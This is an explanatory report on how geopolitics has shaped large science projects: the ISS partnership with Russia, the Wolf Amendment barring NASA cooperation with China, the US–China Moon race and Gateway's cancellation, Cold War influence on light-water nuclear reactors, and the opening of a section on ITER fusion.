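Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 ended most of its space projects with Western countries, but the International Space Station continued. The European Space Agency dropped Russia from a Mars rover mission that was due to launch that September, and the rover is now scheduled to launch in 2028.

Neither the Russian nor the American segment can easily run alone. Russian engines provide most of the thrust that raises the station's orbit, although American cargo ships have also raised it in recent years. American solar arrays supply much of the Russian segment's electricity, and American gyroscopes normally keep the station pointing the right way. At least one person from each country has to be on board to operate the two segments. In 2022 the two space agencies therefore agreed that each would carry one of the other's crew members on its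 flights without payment, so that both countries would still have someone aboard if one spacecraft was grounded.

Despite this dependence, Russia threatened in July 2022 to leave the station after 2024. It later committed to stay only until 2028, two years less than the other partners. In July 2026 it agreed to stay until 2030 and extended the exchange of seats, according to SpacePolicyOnline.com's *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026). Dmitry Bakanov, head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, told Russia's prime minister that the Americans had asked for the extension because the station consists of two segments, according to Infobae's *Rusia aprueba extender la explotación de su segmento en la EEI* (2026).

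Each side is also affected by faults in the other's equipment. Since 2019 air has been leaking from a tunnel at the end of Zvezda that leads to a docking port, and NASA and Roscosmos disagree about how serious this is. On 5 June 2026 five of the seven people on board sheltered in a Crew Dragon while Russian cosmonauts prepared to make repairs. In late October Bakanov denied that the tunnel would be closed, according to Kommersant's *Грузовой корабль «Прогресс МС-36» с «Теледроидом» пристыковался к МКС*. But Wall reported in November that it had been sealed off, and the cargo ship that arrived on 26 November docked at a different port.

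### Bringing it down

The partners plan to steer the station into a remote part of the Pacific. NASA is paying SpaceX $843 million for a vehicle to make the final push, and two Progress ships will help. They are due to start lowering the station's orbit in 2028, and the process will take about two years, a Roscosmos representative said in Sputnik's *俄“进步”号飞船和美国USDV航天器将共同引导国际空间站降轨* (2026).

These dates may change. Russia is discussing an extension to 2032 with its partners, according to Vesti Kavkaza's *International Space Station operations may be extended until 2032*. Members of Congress also want an extension, Turner (2026) reported in *NASA astronauts briefly shelter in 'safe haven' procedure following worsening leaks*. One reason for extending is that no replacement is ready. NASA asked companies for commercial station plans in October 2026 and expects to award contracts in spring 2027.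 Russia plans to launch the first module of its own station in 2028. China, which American law largely keeps out of NASA's projects, already has its own station.

### Did the partnership slow the station or save it?

The events of the 1990s support critics of the partnership. By 1999 the station was about two years behind schedule, and FlightGlobal named the late service module as one of the causes. By GAO's estimates, Russian participation added roughly $3 billion to NASA's costs, not counting the indirect cost of delay.

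But assembly finished nine years late, and even if Russia caused all of the first two years of delay, it did not cause the other seven. NASA's inspector general did not list Russia among the main causes of the delays and extra cost, which were engineering that proved harder than NASA had expected, changes in federal funding priorities, and the loss of the Shuttles *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003. An American station would have faced these problems too.

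The partnership with Russia may have saved the station in Congress, as its supporters often say, but the vote counts are not quite enough to show it. In June 1994, after Russia had joined, the House voted 278 to 155 against another attempt to end the project. The margin was 123 votes, up from 24 a year earlier. AIP (1994) named the Russian agreement as a key factor, along with the redesign and cost-cutting. Even if the agreement produced the whole increase, the station would have survived the 1994 vote without it by about 24 votes. But opponents could have tried again every year, and a project that was late and over budget might not have kept winning.

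The loss of *Columbia*, which grounded the Shuttle for more than two years, is better evidence. Without Russia's Soyuz and Progress, NASA would have had no way to send crews or supplies to the half-built station, or to raise its orbit, during that time. Engineers might have kept it running from the ground, but failures on board have often needed a crew to repair them. Congress would also have had to decide whether to risk more Shuttle flights for an empty station.

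The partnership therefore probably delayed the station by a year or two at the start but made it much more likely to be finished. Keeping the station running still costs about $4.1 billion a year, or 16% of NASA's budget in 2023 and 2024, and some of that money might otherwise have gone towards an earlier return to the Moon.

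## China's exclusion from NASA projects and the new Moon race

No Chinese astronaut has ever visited the International Space Station. In October 2007, a Chinese vice minister of science said China hoped to become the project's seventeenth partner, but the United States kept it out. Since 2011, American law has also barred NASA from almost all direct work with China. China now has its own space station, and both countries plan to land people near the Moon's south pole by about 2030.

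### What the Wolf Amendment forbids

The law is usually called the Wolf Amendment, after Frank Wolf, a Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA. It is a clause in annual spending bills, so Congress has to keep renewing it, and has done so since the first version in April 2011. *Did Exclusion Ignite China's Drive to Compete in Space Station Technology?* (Hung, 2022) reprints that version, which barred NASA and the White House science office from using federal money to work "bilaterally in any way with China", or with a Chinese-owned company, unless a later law expressly allowed it. It also barred them from spending federal money to host official Chinese visitors at NASA sites.

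Congress later extended the ban to the National Space Council, which advises the president, and added an exception. An agency may go ahead with an activity if it certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the activity carries no risk of passing on technology or data that matters to national or economic security. It must also certify that the activity will not knowingly involve officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights abuses. The agency must submit the certification to Congress at least 30 days in advance.

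The ban covers only bilateral dealings, so NASA officials still meet Chinese officials at the United Nations and international conferences. It does not apply to other parts of the US government, such as the weather agency or the armed forces.

Wolf wanted to keep American technology away from China's military and to avoid rewarding a government that abused human rights. The worry about technology dated back to at least 1999, when a congressional committee alleged that advice from American satellite makers could help China improve its long-range missiles. China added to the distrust in 2007 by destroying a satellite in a weapons test.

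The amendment also arose from a dispute over who controls foreign policy. NASA's head, Charles Bolden, visited China in 2010 to explore joint work, against Wolf's wishes, and later recalled Wolf promising to "make us pay". *Should the Wolf Amendment Be Repealed?* (Hart, Cheng and Weeden, 2025), a published debate, presents both sides of this story. When the White House science adviser kept meeting Chinese officials after the law passed, Congress cut the adviser's budget.

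The amendment has discouraged more contact than it forbids. In 2013 NASA barred Chinese researchers, including one who worked at Yale, from a conference about its Kepler space telescope. Several prominent astronomers boycotted the meeting, and Wolf himself wrote to NASA that the law did not cover such events. In 2023 NASA had to go through the certification process before American scientists could apply to study Moon rocks that China had collected.

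### Did exclusion speed China up?

China sent its first astronaut into orbit in 2003. It launched a small temporary station, Tiangong-1, in September 2011 and a second one in 2016. China launched the core of its permanent station, Tiangong, in April 2021 and finished assembling the station in late 2022. Tiangong is about a fifth of the size of the International Space Station.

China's robotic Moon programme, Chang'e, put a rover on the Moon in 2013 with Chang'e-3. Chang'e-5 brought back 1,731 grams of rock and soil in 2020, and Chang'e-6 collected the first samples from the far side in 2024. No other country has collected samples there (WTOP News, *Una nueva carrera espacial se desarrolla en el polo sur*, 2026).

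Opponents of the amendment often say that it made China move faster. The Space Review's *Tame the wolf, release the panda* makes this argument. Dan Hart, a former space executive who argues for repeal in the 2025 debate, makes it more cautiously. They reason that a country without access to a shared station has to build its own, and that the insult gave Chinese leaders an extra motive.

Hung, a lawyer, tested the claim by comparing the history of the amendment with that of Chinese space planning. On 21 September 1992 China's leaders approved Project 921, a programme to put astronauts in orbit, then practise docking with small temporary stations, and finally build a permanent one. China has followed it ever since. Tiangong-1 flew only five months after the amendment passed, too soon to be a response to it. Hung concludes that exclusion had at most a minor effect on China's pace.

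The study relies on dates and documents and does not estimate what China would have done without the law. The 1992 plan also does not show whether the law changed the pace of work, because a government can speed up or neglect an old plan. China's timetable just before the amendment is a better guide. In October 2010, the Chinese government said it would complete a large station around 2020. It finished about two years late, partly because its biggest rocket failed in 2017. This delay is hard to reconcile with the idea that exclusion sped up the work. At most, exclusion may have helped keep the delay short.

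Exclusion probably had more effect on how much work was duplicated. If the United States had welcomed China in 2007, China might have built a module for the shared station and put off its own, much as Russia turned the core of its planned Mir-2 station into Zvezda. The partners would also have gained a third country able to launch crews, which could have been useful between 2011 and 2020, when Russia's Soyuz was their only way to send people to the station.

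### The case for keeping the ban

Dean Cheng, an analyst of Chinese security policy, defends the amendment in the same debate. He argues that no American policy could have discouraged China's space ambitions, so China's continued progress is not a fair reason to call the amendment a failure. China's leaders have treated space as a national priority since 1958, when Mao Zedong called for a Chinese satellite.

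Cheng objects to cooperation mainly because NASA would be working with the Chinese military, which also conducts cyber espionage against the United States. The military staffs China's launch sites and other space facilities, and a senior officer heads the office that runs the country's human spaceflight. China also does not publish what it spends on space.

Cheng also thinks that cooperation in space results from better relations and does not cause them. The Apollo-Soyuz flight came after the American and Soviet governments had begun to ease tensions, and Russia joined the space station after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Hart replies that the Apollo-Soyuz talks took place in the middle of the Cold War, and that export controls already protect nearly all space technology. He is right about the export controls, so the amendment is largely redundant as a safeguard. But the history supports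 Cheng on timing, since Kennedy's offer of a joint Moon flight failed in 1963 because the political conditions of 1972 did not yet exist.

Neither party in Congress has tried hard to repeal the amendment, and some politicians want to enforce it more strictly. In February 2026, two senior Republicans asked NASA and the FBI whether a NASA-funded paper with Chinese co-authors had broken the law, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek NASA, FBI investigation into China-linked research* (2026). The White House budget office has proposed a rule that would effectively extend the ban to all federally funded science. The rule was due to take effect in December 2026, according to Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), which cites the Washington Post. About 88% of the 50,000 public comments the Post analysed were negative.

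### The damaged capsule of November 2025

An emergency on Tiangong showed how little China and the United States could do for each other's crews. In early November 2025, three Chinese astronauts were about to come home when inspections suggested that debris had hit their capsule, Shenzhou-20, which had a damaged window. They landed on 14 November in Shenzhou-21, which had just brought their replacements. That left the new crew with only the damaged capsule until an uncrewed one, Shenzhou-22, arrived 11 days later.

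Some people online called for SpaceX to send a Dragon capsule. The Space Review's *Revisiting the Wolf Amendment after 15 years* explains why this was unlikely. Dragon and Shenzhou have different docking systems, and engineers would have needed help from both governments to make them work together. The Wolf Amendment would also have slowed this help, since its exception requires 30 days' notice and the whole emergency lasted about 20 days.

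The lack of contact did no harm, because China had another rocket and capsule nearly ready, and there is no sign that it wanted American help. But if a fire or an air leak had forced the crew to leave during those 11 days, they would have had to return in a capsule that their own managers had judged unsafe. By contrast, Russian capsules carried crews to and from the International Space Station after the loss of *Columbia*.

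Rescue on the Moon would be even harder. The United States and China have both signed a treaty that obliges them to help astronauts in distress. But Hart points out that an astronaut cannot give oxygen to a colleague from another country without the right connector and pressure setting. Engineers would have to agree on these specifications years before anyone needed them.

### Two routes to the lunar south pole

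In Artemis, NASA's return to the Moon, crews travel in the Orion capsule on the Space Launch System (SLS) rocket, and SpaceX and Blue Origin are building landers. China plans to use a new rocket, Long March 10, with the Mengzhou crew capsule and the Lanyue lander. Chinese officials presented the planned steps at a conference in Beijing at the start of November 2026, according to Marcia Smith's *China Plans “Two Launches, Lunar Orbit Rendezvous” to Land Taikonauts on Moon* (2026).

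| Year | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Artemis II carried four people around the Moon in April | Mengzhou passed a launch-escape test in February |
| 2027 | Artemis III: a crew in Orion docks with two test landers in Earth orbit | Mengzhou flies to Tiangong without a crew |
| 2028 | Artemis IV: first crewed landing | Lanyue lands without a crew and returns to lunar orbit |
| 2029 | Further landings | Full rehearsal without a crew, using two rockets |
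| Before 2030 | | First crewed landing |

China's last two steps, a rehearsal and a crewed landing, leave little room for delay. To land a crew before 2030, China must do so in the same year as the rehearsal, though Smith describes the landing as taking place in 2030.

The American and Chinese plans carry different risks. Artemis has two crewed test flights before its first landing, and Apollo had four. China plans none beyond Earth orbit, so the first Chinese crew to fly to the Moon would also be the first to land on it. But China will have rehearsed the entire journey without a crew, using the same vehicles.

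By early December 2026, much of the hardware for a landing had never been to space:

- SpaceX had not flown the lunar version of its Starship, or the depot and tankers that must refuel it in Earth orbit.
- Blue Origin had not flown either of its Blue Moon landers, the smaller Mark 1 for cargo or the Mark 2 for crews.
- China had not flown Lanyue or the full-size Long March 10, and the finished Mengzhou had not been in orbit.
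- Neither country had used its new moonwalking suits in space.

The United States is ahead in getting astronauts to the Moon, because SLS and Orion have already carried a crew there and back, but it is having difficulty with the landing. SpaceX caught a returning Starship upper stage with its launch tower in November, but it has yet to transfer large amounts of fuel between two ships in orbit, which it hopes to demonstrate in early 2027. Nautilus (2026) reports that Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket exploded on its only launch pad in May and may not fly again until January.

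NASA will choose between the SpaceX and Blue Origin landers as late as it can, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*. Paying for both is useful because a fuel-transfer problem at SpaceX would not stop Blue Origin. But both landers depend on the SLS rocket and the Orion capsule, so a fault in the rocket or capsule would stop both. According to Nautilus, the American landing date is more likely to slip than China's. China has also fallen behind schedule on Mengzhou's flight to Tiangong, which was originally due in 2026.

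### What the winner would gain

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming territory on the Moon, but the first to arrive could still occupy the best sites for a base and set a precedent. Only a few places near the south pole combine long hours of sunlight, level ground and nearby ice, which a base could turn into water, air and rocket fuel.

Each side has recruited partners for its own plans. In 2020 the United States launched the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for civil activity in space that 76 countries have signed. The accords allow for temporary "safety zones" around a country's operations, where others should avoid interfering. China has not signed them and is planning a base called the International Lunar Research Station with Russia and other partners.

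Thailand has joined both the US-led Artemis Accords and the China-led International Lunar Research Station, but the two groups have no shared process for deciding who may work where on the Moon. Without one, a lead of a year or two would matter more than it did in 1969, when nobody intended to stay. It would still decide little by itself, because holding a site means returning to it year after year.

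### A race without race money

In March 2019 Vice President Mike Pence told NASA to land astronauts on the Moon by 2024 instead of 2028. He said the country was in a space race again and mentioned China's recent landing on the far side of the Moon. NASA moved the date to 2025 in November 2021, to September 2026 in January 2024, and to mid-2027 in December 2024. In February 2026 its new head, Jared Isaacman, turned Artemis III, the planned landing mission, into a test in Earth orbit and moved the landing back to 2028.

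The delays had several technical causes, including damage to Orion's heat shield and late spacesuits. A funding shortfall also contributed. For 2021, the first full year of lander development, Congress provided about a quarter of what NASA requested for landers.

NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman talks about the contest much as politicians did in the 1960s. In a speech on 23 October 2026, he said that the United States was "very much in a new space race" and blamed inertia and misplaced priorities for how close China had come (Cowing, 2026).

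NASA received $24.9 billion in 2025, less than 0.4% of federal spending, compared with 4.4% in 1966, during the Apollo programme. In May 2025 the White House requested $18.8 billion for the following year, according to The Space Review's *Budget cuts and the fraying of international partnerships* (2025). In July Congress gave NASA almost $10 billion more, to be spent over several years and mostly on human spaceflight. Congress also rejected the proposed cut, and in January 2026 the president signed a law with nearly full funding, according to Kiraly and Koeppel's *NASA is funded. Now what?* (2026). For 2027 the White House again proposed a large cut, taking $3.4 billion from NASA's science programmes.

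So far, rivalry with China has helped protect NASA's budget in Congress but has not produced anything like the increase of the 1960s. It has had more influence on how NASA spends its money. In March 2026 the agency said it would spend about $20 billion over seven years on a base at the Moon's south pole. Isaacman said NASA "doesn't have a top-line problem" and was choosing where to concentrate, according to The Planetary Society's *'Ignition'* (2026). Much of the money for the base would have to come from other projects.

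NASA's work shows some signs of speeding up. NASA (2026) says that it has roughly halved the time needed to prepare the Artemis III hardware, and that its own engineers redesigned, built and tested a fuel-line part in five months for about a tenth of an outside supplier's estimate. Whether this leads to an earlier landing will depend mostly on the two landers.

### The end of Gateway

The largest project to lose out was Gateway, a small station planned for orbit around the Moon, where crews would have stopped on their way to the surface. NASA was building the first two sections. Europe, Japan, Canada and the United Arab Emirates had agreed to contribute most of the rest in kind, as on the International Space Station.

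On 24 March 2026 Isaacman announced that NASA would "pause Gateway in its current form" and turn to equipment for the lunar surface, Daily Sabah's *NASA pivots to Moon base with $20B plan, puts Gateway on hold* (2026) reported. NASA aimed to land on the Moon before President Trump's term ends in January 2029 and then build the base. Digi24's *NASA recuperează tehnologia unei stații spațiale anulate* gives the need for speed as one reason for the decision, made while China's plans were advancing steadily.

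Competition with China was one of several reasons the United States cancelled Gateway. The White House had already proposed cancelling the station in its May 2025 budget, mainly to save money. Isaacman also mentioned problems with existing hardware, and Lenta.ru's *Европа продолжит создание отменной США окололунной станции Gateway* (2026) reported corrosion in HALO, the American living quarters. Critics had long argued that a landing did not need a station in lunar orbit. The race made it easier to act on these doubts and gave the partners' objections less weight.

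Europe's living module, I-Hab, was already in production in Turin, Canada had a contract worth about $715 million for a robotic arm, and Japan was supplying life support and batteries. The Space Review's *After Gateway* (2026) puts the value of the partners' stranded hardware at up to $3 billion to $4 billion, although this is a rough figure from an advocate of a separate programme without the United States.

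The decision surprised several partners, according to the Atlantic Council's *Repurposing NASA's Gateway partnerships in the face of 'Ignition'* (2026). The Emirati space centre promised to support the new plan. The Canadian company building the arm was more guarded, and Josef Aschbacher, head of the European Space Agency (ESA), wanted immediate talks about Europe's role. None of them could stop NASA. They had no hold over the United States comparable to the treaty with France that, as Britain found in 1964, made Concorde almost impossible to abandon.

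Some of the hardware now has a new use. In August the American company Northrop Grumman said it would use HALO's electrical and mechanical parts in three robotic missions to the lunar surface, but gave no dates. In September Italy committed $5 billion to a habitat for NASA's Moon base (Parsonson, *Italy to Spend Over $5 Billion to Send Two Astronauts*, 2026). Europe's largest pieces have no confirmed destination. Engineers finished testing Lunar Link, the station's European radio system, in October, but ESA says it is still studying what to do with the system (*Lunar Link complete and ready for a new adventure*, 2026).

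The change has also made European governments less willing to depend on NASA. In September, in ESA's *A call to boost European space exploration*, they called for a mix of international cooperation and "targeted autonomy" on the Moon. Their ministers will discuss the options in Rome on 15 December 2026, but ESA (2026) does not expect them to decide on major funding until 2028, the year NASA hopes to land on the Moon.

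## How Cold War rivalry shaped the choice of nuclear reactor

Nuclear power stations supply roughly 10% of the world's electricity, according to *Hyman Rickover and the Birth of Nuclear Power* (Clare, 2026). Most use light-water reactors, a family of designs that the US Navy first developed for submarines. In 1954 the US government's nuclear agency ranked the submarine version last of five designs for long-term cost. Economists and historians still disagree about whether the Cold War led the world to adopt the wrong reactor.

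### Three kinds of reactor

Fission reactors split uranium atoms, unlike fusion reactors, which would join light atoms and do not yet supply electricity. Each split releases heat and neutrons, and the neutrons can split more atoms. Slow neutrons do this best, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down. Reactors also need a coolant to carry the heat away.

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. The main designs of the 1950s dealt with this scarcity differently:

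- Light-water reactors use ordinary water as both moderator and coolant. Water absorbs some neutrons, so the fuel needs enrichment, which raises its share of uranium-235 to a few per cent. In the pressurised-water type, high pressure keeps the water liquid, and its heat makes steam in a separate circuit. In the boiling-water type, the water boils in the reactor and the steam drives the turbine directly.
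- Gas-graphite reactors use graphite blocks as the moderator and carbon dioxide as the coolant. Graphite absorbs so few neutrons that natural uranium will do, but the reactor has to be very large.
- Heavy-water reactors use water whose hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron. They can also run on natural uranium, but separating heavy water from ordinary water is expensive.

The United States had built huge uranium enrichment plants to make bombs. Britain, France and Canada had little or no enrichment capacity in the early 1950s, so Britain and France began with gas-graphite reactors and Canada with heavy-water reactors.

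### From submarine to power station

After a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy failed, the United States devoted almost all its nuclear resources to defence for the next six years. In the official history *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, Holl, Anders and Buck (1986) add that a shortage of uranium ruled out civilian power reactors in those years.

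The Navy wanted a submarine that could stay underwater for weeks, which ruled out diesel engines because they need air. Hyman Rickover, a naval officer who also held a post at the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear work, drafted the requirement. The head of the Navy signed it in August 1949, according to War on the Rocks. Light water suited a submarine because the reactor could be small and naval engineers already knew how to handle hot water under pressure. The first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, went to sea in January 1955. The Navy tried liquid sodium as a coolant in the second, *Seawolf*, but soon replaced that reactor with a light-water one.

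By then Westinghouse, which built the *Nautilus* reactor, had started on a larger version for an aircraft carrier. In spring 1953 President Eisenhower's government cancelled the carrier reactor to save money. It also cut a sodium-graphite reactor, which the commission had planned as a step towards civilian power. The commission then asked to finish the carrier reactor as a power station.

The National Security Council agreed on 6 May 1953, and the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 143d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) gives the reasons. Lewis Strauss, soon to become the commission's chairman, said the converted reactor would cost much less to build than the sodium one because the Navy had already taken the work so far. Completing it would cost about $100 million. Eisenhower did not want a gap in civilian development, or "to throw away Government money already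 spent". Nobody in the published minutes argued that light water would produce the cheapest electricity or mentioned Soviet reactors.

Congress then asked the commission for a five-year plan. The commission chose five ideas from about 80, and Davis (2014) reproduces its rankings in *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace*. The engineer Theodore Stern summarised other estimates from 1954, in mills (tenths of a US cent) per kilowatt-hour, which put the designs in a different order.

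| Design | Ready for a large test | Commission's rank for long-term cost | Stern's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressurised water | In 2 to 3 years | 5th | 6.8 mills |
| Sodium-graphite | In 2 to 3 years | 4th | 10.3 mills |
| Boiling water | Within 5 years | 3rd | 6.4 mills |
| Fast breeder, which makes more fuel than it uses | After 5 years or more | 2nd | 6.5 mills |
| Homogeneous, with fuel dissolved in liquid | After 5 years or more | 1st | |

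Stern thought that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 mills might fall within the margin of error. The commission had a much better idea of which reactor it could build soon than of which would be cheapest in the end.

The converted carrier reactor was built at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. Duquesne Light, a local utility, provided the site and the turbines and paid $5 million towards the reactor, while Rickover's staff directed the work. The reactor started up on 2 December 1957 (Davis 2017, *Shippingport Atomic Power Station*). Shippingport was the first full-scale nuclear power station in the United States. However, the Soviet Union had been sending electricity from a small reactor to its grid since June 1954, and Britain had opened Calder Hall, a much larger gas-graphite station, in October 1956.

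### Atoms for Peace and the export race

On 8 December 1953, seven months after the council's decision on the carrier reactor, Eisenhower gave the "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations. He proposed that countries give nuclear material to an international agency, which would put it to peaceful use. The policy that followed opened American nuclear technology to friendly countries. By 1961 the United States had 14 agreements on power reactors and 38 on research reactors. Atoms for Peace gave American companies a way to sell light-water reactors abroad, although it did not select that design.

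In February 1955, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council that he dreaded the results if the Soviets got ahead in civilian nuclear power, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). The council also discussed a joint reactor experiment with foreign scientists. Strauss objected that it would be a "Tower of Babel" and would give away advanced designs, and the military chiefs thought it would slow the work. Eisenhower was not much impressed with the idea either.

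A year later, American officials worried that the Soviet Union would be first to offer other countries a small power reactor. They had ordered a 10-megawatt model for export, but Strauss saw no point in that size if a 40-megawatt reactor could make cheaper electricity. Dulles admitted that American propaganda had "outrun our technical ability", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 276th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956). The council dropped the size requirement but told the commission to develop export reactors as rapidly as possible, using public money if American leadership required it.

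In 1956 the US Export-Import Bank offered loans to foreign buyers of American reactors. TIME's *ATOMIC ENERGY* described the offer as a sprint ahead in a race with the Soviet Union and Britain. Of the two, Britain proved the stronger commercial rival, selling one gas-graphite station to Italy and another to Japan.

The largest American effort was a 1958 agreement with Euratom, the nuclear community of six western European countries, to build about 1,000 megawatts of capacity. The United States would lend up to $135 million of the estimated $350 million cost. Congress's *EURATOM Cooperation Act of 1958* left the choice of reactor types to the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission and Euratom. But the plan, according to *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, was for American-type reactors running on enriched fuel, and the American designs nearest to commercial use were light-water ones. American subsidies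 covered only reactor types tested in the United States. The programme fell short of its goal because coal was plentiful in Europe and Middle Eastern oil was cheap, but it produced three power stations, all with light-water reactors.

Orders rose sharply only when American manufacturers cut their prices. In 1963 General Electric offered to build a station at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price and to pay any extra costs itself. It promised electricity at 4 mills (0.4 cents) per kilowatt-hour, 60% below the Atomic Energy Commission's 1962 figure. American utilities ordered 13 nuclear stations between 1962 and 1965. France gave up its own gas-graphite design in 1969 and switched to light-water reactors.

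### Cowan's argument

The economist Robin Cowan (1990) argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that light water was inferior to other reactor designs and dominated mainly because the Navy had adopted it early and developed it heavily. Cowan used this history as an example of technological lock-in, in which an early lead makes a technology very hard to displace, even by one that could have been better.

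A technology has increasing returns to adoption if it gets better or cheaper as more people use it. Cowan cites an estimate by Martin Zimmerman that completing the first nuclear plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing the second cut it by another 4%. Suppose the first plant of design A costs 100, so that after two plants the price is about 84. A rival, design B, would cost 95 for its first plant and about 80 after two. Each utility comparing current prices would pay 84 for A rather than 95 for B, so nobody would build the first B plant, which is needed to start bringing B's price down.

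Cowan's argument also assumes that nobody knew at first which reactor design was best. He compares choosing a reactor to playing a slot machine with several arms that pay out at different, unknown rates. The gambler learns about an arm only by pulling it. If an early arm pays reasonably well, it can make sense to keep pulling it and never find out that another pays better. A utility has even less incentive to experiment, because it would bear the whole cost of a failed reactor while its competitors learned from the result for free.

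The last premise is that an early push came from outside the market. The Navy wanted a compact engine and cared little about the price of electricity. By the end of 1960 the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction. Westinghouse and General Electric had learned from this work and were already building power stations at home and in Europe.

The early push is well documented, but increasing returns explain less than they seem to. In the example above, a government could bring B level with A by subsidising a single plant by 11. If B's first plant cost less than 84, utilities would choose it without help. Learning of that size can protect only a slightly inferior design. Many buyers also ordered before there was much experience to learn from. Cowan notes that in 1968 the largest light-water reactor that had run for at least a year produced 200 megawatts,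 while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926. Those buyers were relying on the manufacturers' promises and on each other's confidence, so this form of lock-in depends more on expectations than on skill gained through use.

### Was light water a bad choice?

Cowan's claim that light water was inferior is the hardest part of the argument to establish. Cowan defines the superior technology as the one that would have brought the greatest net benefit if it had been the one to survive. Nobody can observe that benefit for the other designs, because none of them received as much money and practice as light water.

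Up to 1987, heavy-water reactors had produced a larger share of their maximum possible output than light-water reactors. But Cowan notes that the gap narrows considerably when each country counts equally, because light-water reactors in Belgium and Sweden ran extremely well. So management and regulation account for part of the difference. Heavy-water plants also need a large stock of expensive heavy water, so higher output doesn't necessarily mean lower costs.

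France and South Korea are the usual evidence that light water was a sound choice. France built more than 50 pressurised-water reactors and gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. South Korea also bought four Canadian heavy-water reactors, so it could compare the two types, and it chose light water for the rest of its fleet. These successes show that the design can work very well in a country that builds the same model repeatedly. They do not refute Cowan, because both countries chose light water after it had gained its lead, when they could buy a design that others had already spent heavily on.

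Britain's experience is stronger evidence against the theory. Britain built 40 gas-graphite power reactors of two generations, with decades of government support, so the design did not fail for lack of that support. This was not a perfect trial of the design, since competing British companies built different versions and had few chances to repeat one. The second generation, the advanced gas-cooled reactor, took far too long to build. Britain ordered the first station, Dungeness B, in 1965, but it produced no electricity until 1983. Some of these reactors did well once running, and Cowan acknowledged that they had looked more reliable than other types since the mid-1980s. Britain still chose a pressurised-water reactor for its next station, Sizewell B.

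The United States also built the other designs in the five-year plan. A sodium-graphite test reactor in California partially melted down in 1959, as did a breeder reactor near Detroit in 1966. Early light-water reactors had faults too, and more money might have solved these problems. But the designs that looked cheapest in 1954 were much harder to operate than their supporters had expected.

Some writers make a stronger claim than Cowan's. *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018), a scholar's blog post, holds that light water blocked designs that were both safer and more economical. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents. The safety claim has some support. China has run two small gas-cooled reactors with graphite moderators commercially since December 2023. In tests,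 they cooled down without emergency systems after operators cut the power to their cooling. If engineers could have perfected such reactors decades earlier, lock-in delayed a safer design. But nobody has yet shown that these reactors can produce electricity as cheaply as large light-water plants, so the claim that the world gave up a more economical design remains unproven.

### A large effect on design and a small one on speed

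The Cold War very probably decided which reactor came first. Without the submarine programme, the United States would have had no half-finished carrier reactor to convert in 1953, and the commission would probably have built its sodium-graphite plant or waited for the boiling-water design. Light water might well have become the standard anyway, since boiling water was already the cheapest option in Stern's summary. The Soviet case partly supports this, because the country developed its own pressurised-water reactors outside the American market and Russia now builds mostly those. But the Soviet Union had nuclear submarines too, so its choice was not free of military influence.

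Europe's alternative, the gas-graphite reactor, was not politically neutral either. Britain designed Calder Hall mainly to make plutonium for its bombs, and *Political Designs*, a study of two postwar French reactors, treats them as products of national politics. Without the Cold War, gas-graphite would have lost its early sponsors.

Rivalry did much less to speed up civilian nuclear power. In 1956 Senator Albert Gore warned that losing the nuclear power race to the Soviet Union would be "catastrophic" and proposed that the government build six large reactors. Holl and colleagues recount that the bill passed the Senate but failed in the House by 12 votes. Federal spending on demonstration reactors fell in Eisenhower's second term and kept falling under Kennedy, who put the space programme first. Nuclear power had no equivalent of Gagarin's flight, and American utilities had plenty of cheap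 coal. The surge in reactor orders in the 1960s owed more to price competition between General Electric and Westinghouse than to fear of Soviet reactors.

The distortion came from a sensible military choice that a government short of money then reused for civilian power, not from a rush to beat the Soviet Union to cheap electricity. It lasted much longer than the distortion in the Moon programme, where NASA chose a way of landing that met Kennedy's deadline and stopped using it in 1972. Utilities kept ordering light-water reactors because earlier orders had made them the safer purchase. American and European buyers had committed themselves by the late 1960s, and a government that wanted to give another design an equal chance would then have had to pay for much more than one demonstration plant.

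## ITER and the rival fusion programmes

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction at Cadarache in southern France. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building it together, at a cost of more than €20 billion. They originally planned to start it in 2016, but the date is now 2034. By then two smaller machines, China's BEST and the privately built American SPARC, may have reached some of its goals.

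### Fusion and energy gain

Fusion joins light atoms, usually deuterium and tritium, which are heavy forms of hydrogen. Each pair forms a helium nucleus, which carries about a fifth of the energy released, and a neutron, which carries the rest. In ITER the fuel has to reach about 150 million degrees. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have lost their electrons, and no solid container can hold it. A tokamak, designed by Soviet scientists in the 1950s, uses magnets to keep the plasma away from the walls of a doughnut-shaped chamber.

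Physicists measure success by the energy gain, *Q*, which is the fusion power divided by the heating power supplied to the plasma. ITER's target is a gain of 10, or 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, for 400 seconds. The helium produced by fusion carries a fifth of the fusion power and stays in the plasma, heating it. At a gain of 5, this self-heating equals the outside heating, and at a gain of 10 it is twice as large.

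The highest gain (*Q*) from a tokamak so far is about 0.67, which JET, a European machine in Britain, reached in 1997. Even a gain well above 1 would not be enough for a power station, because *Q* leaves out the electricity that the magnets, pumps and cooling systems use.

### Twenty-one years to an agreement

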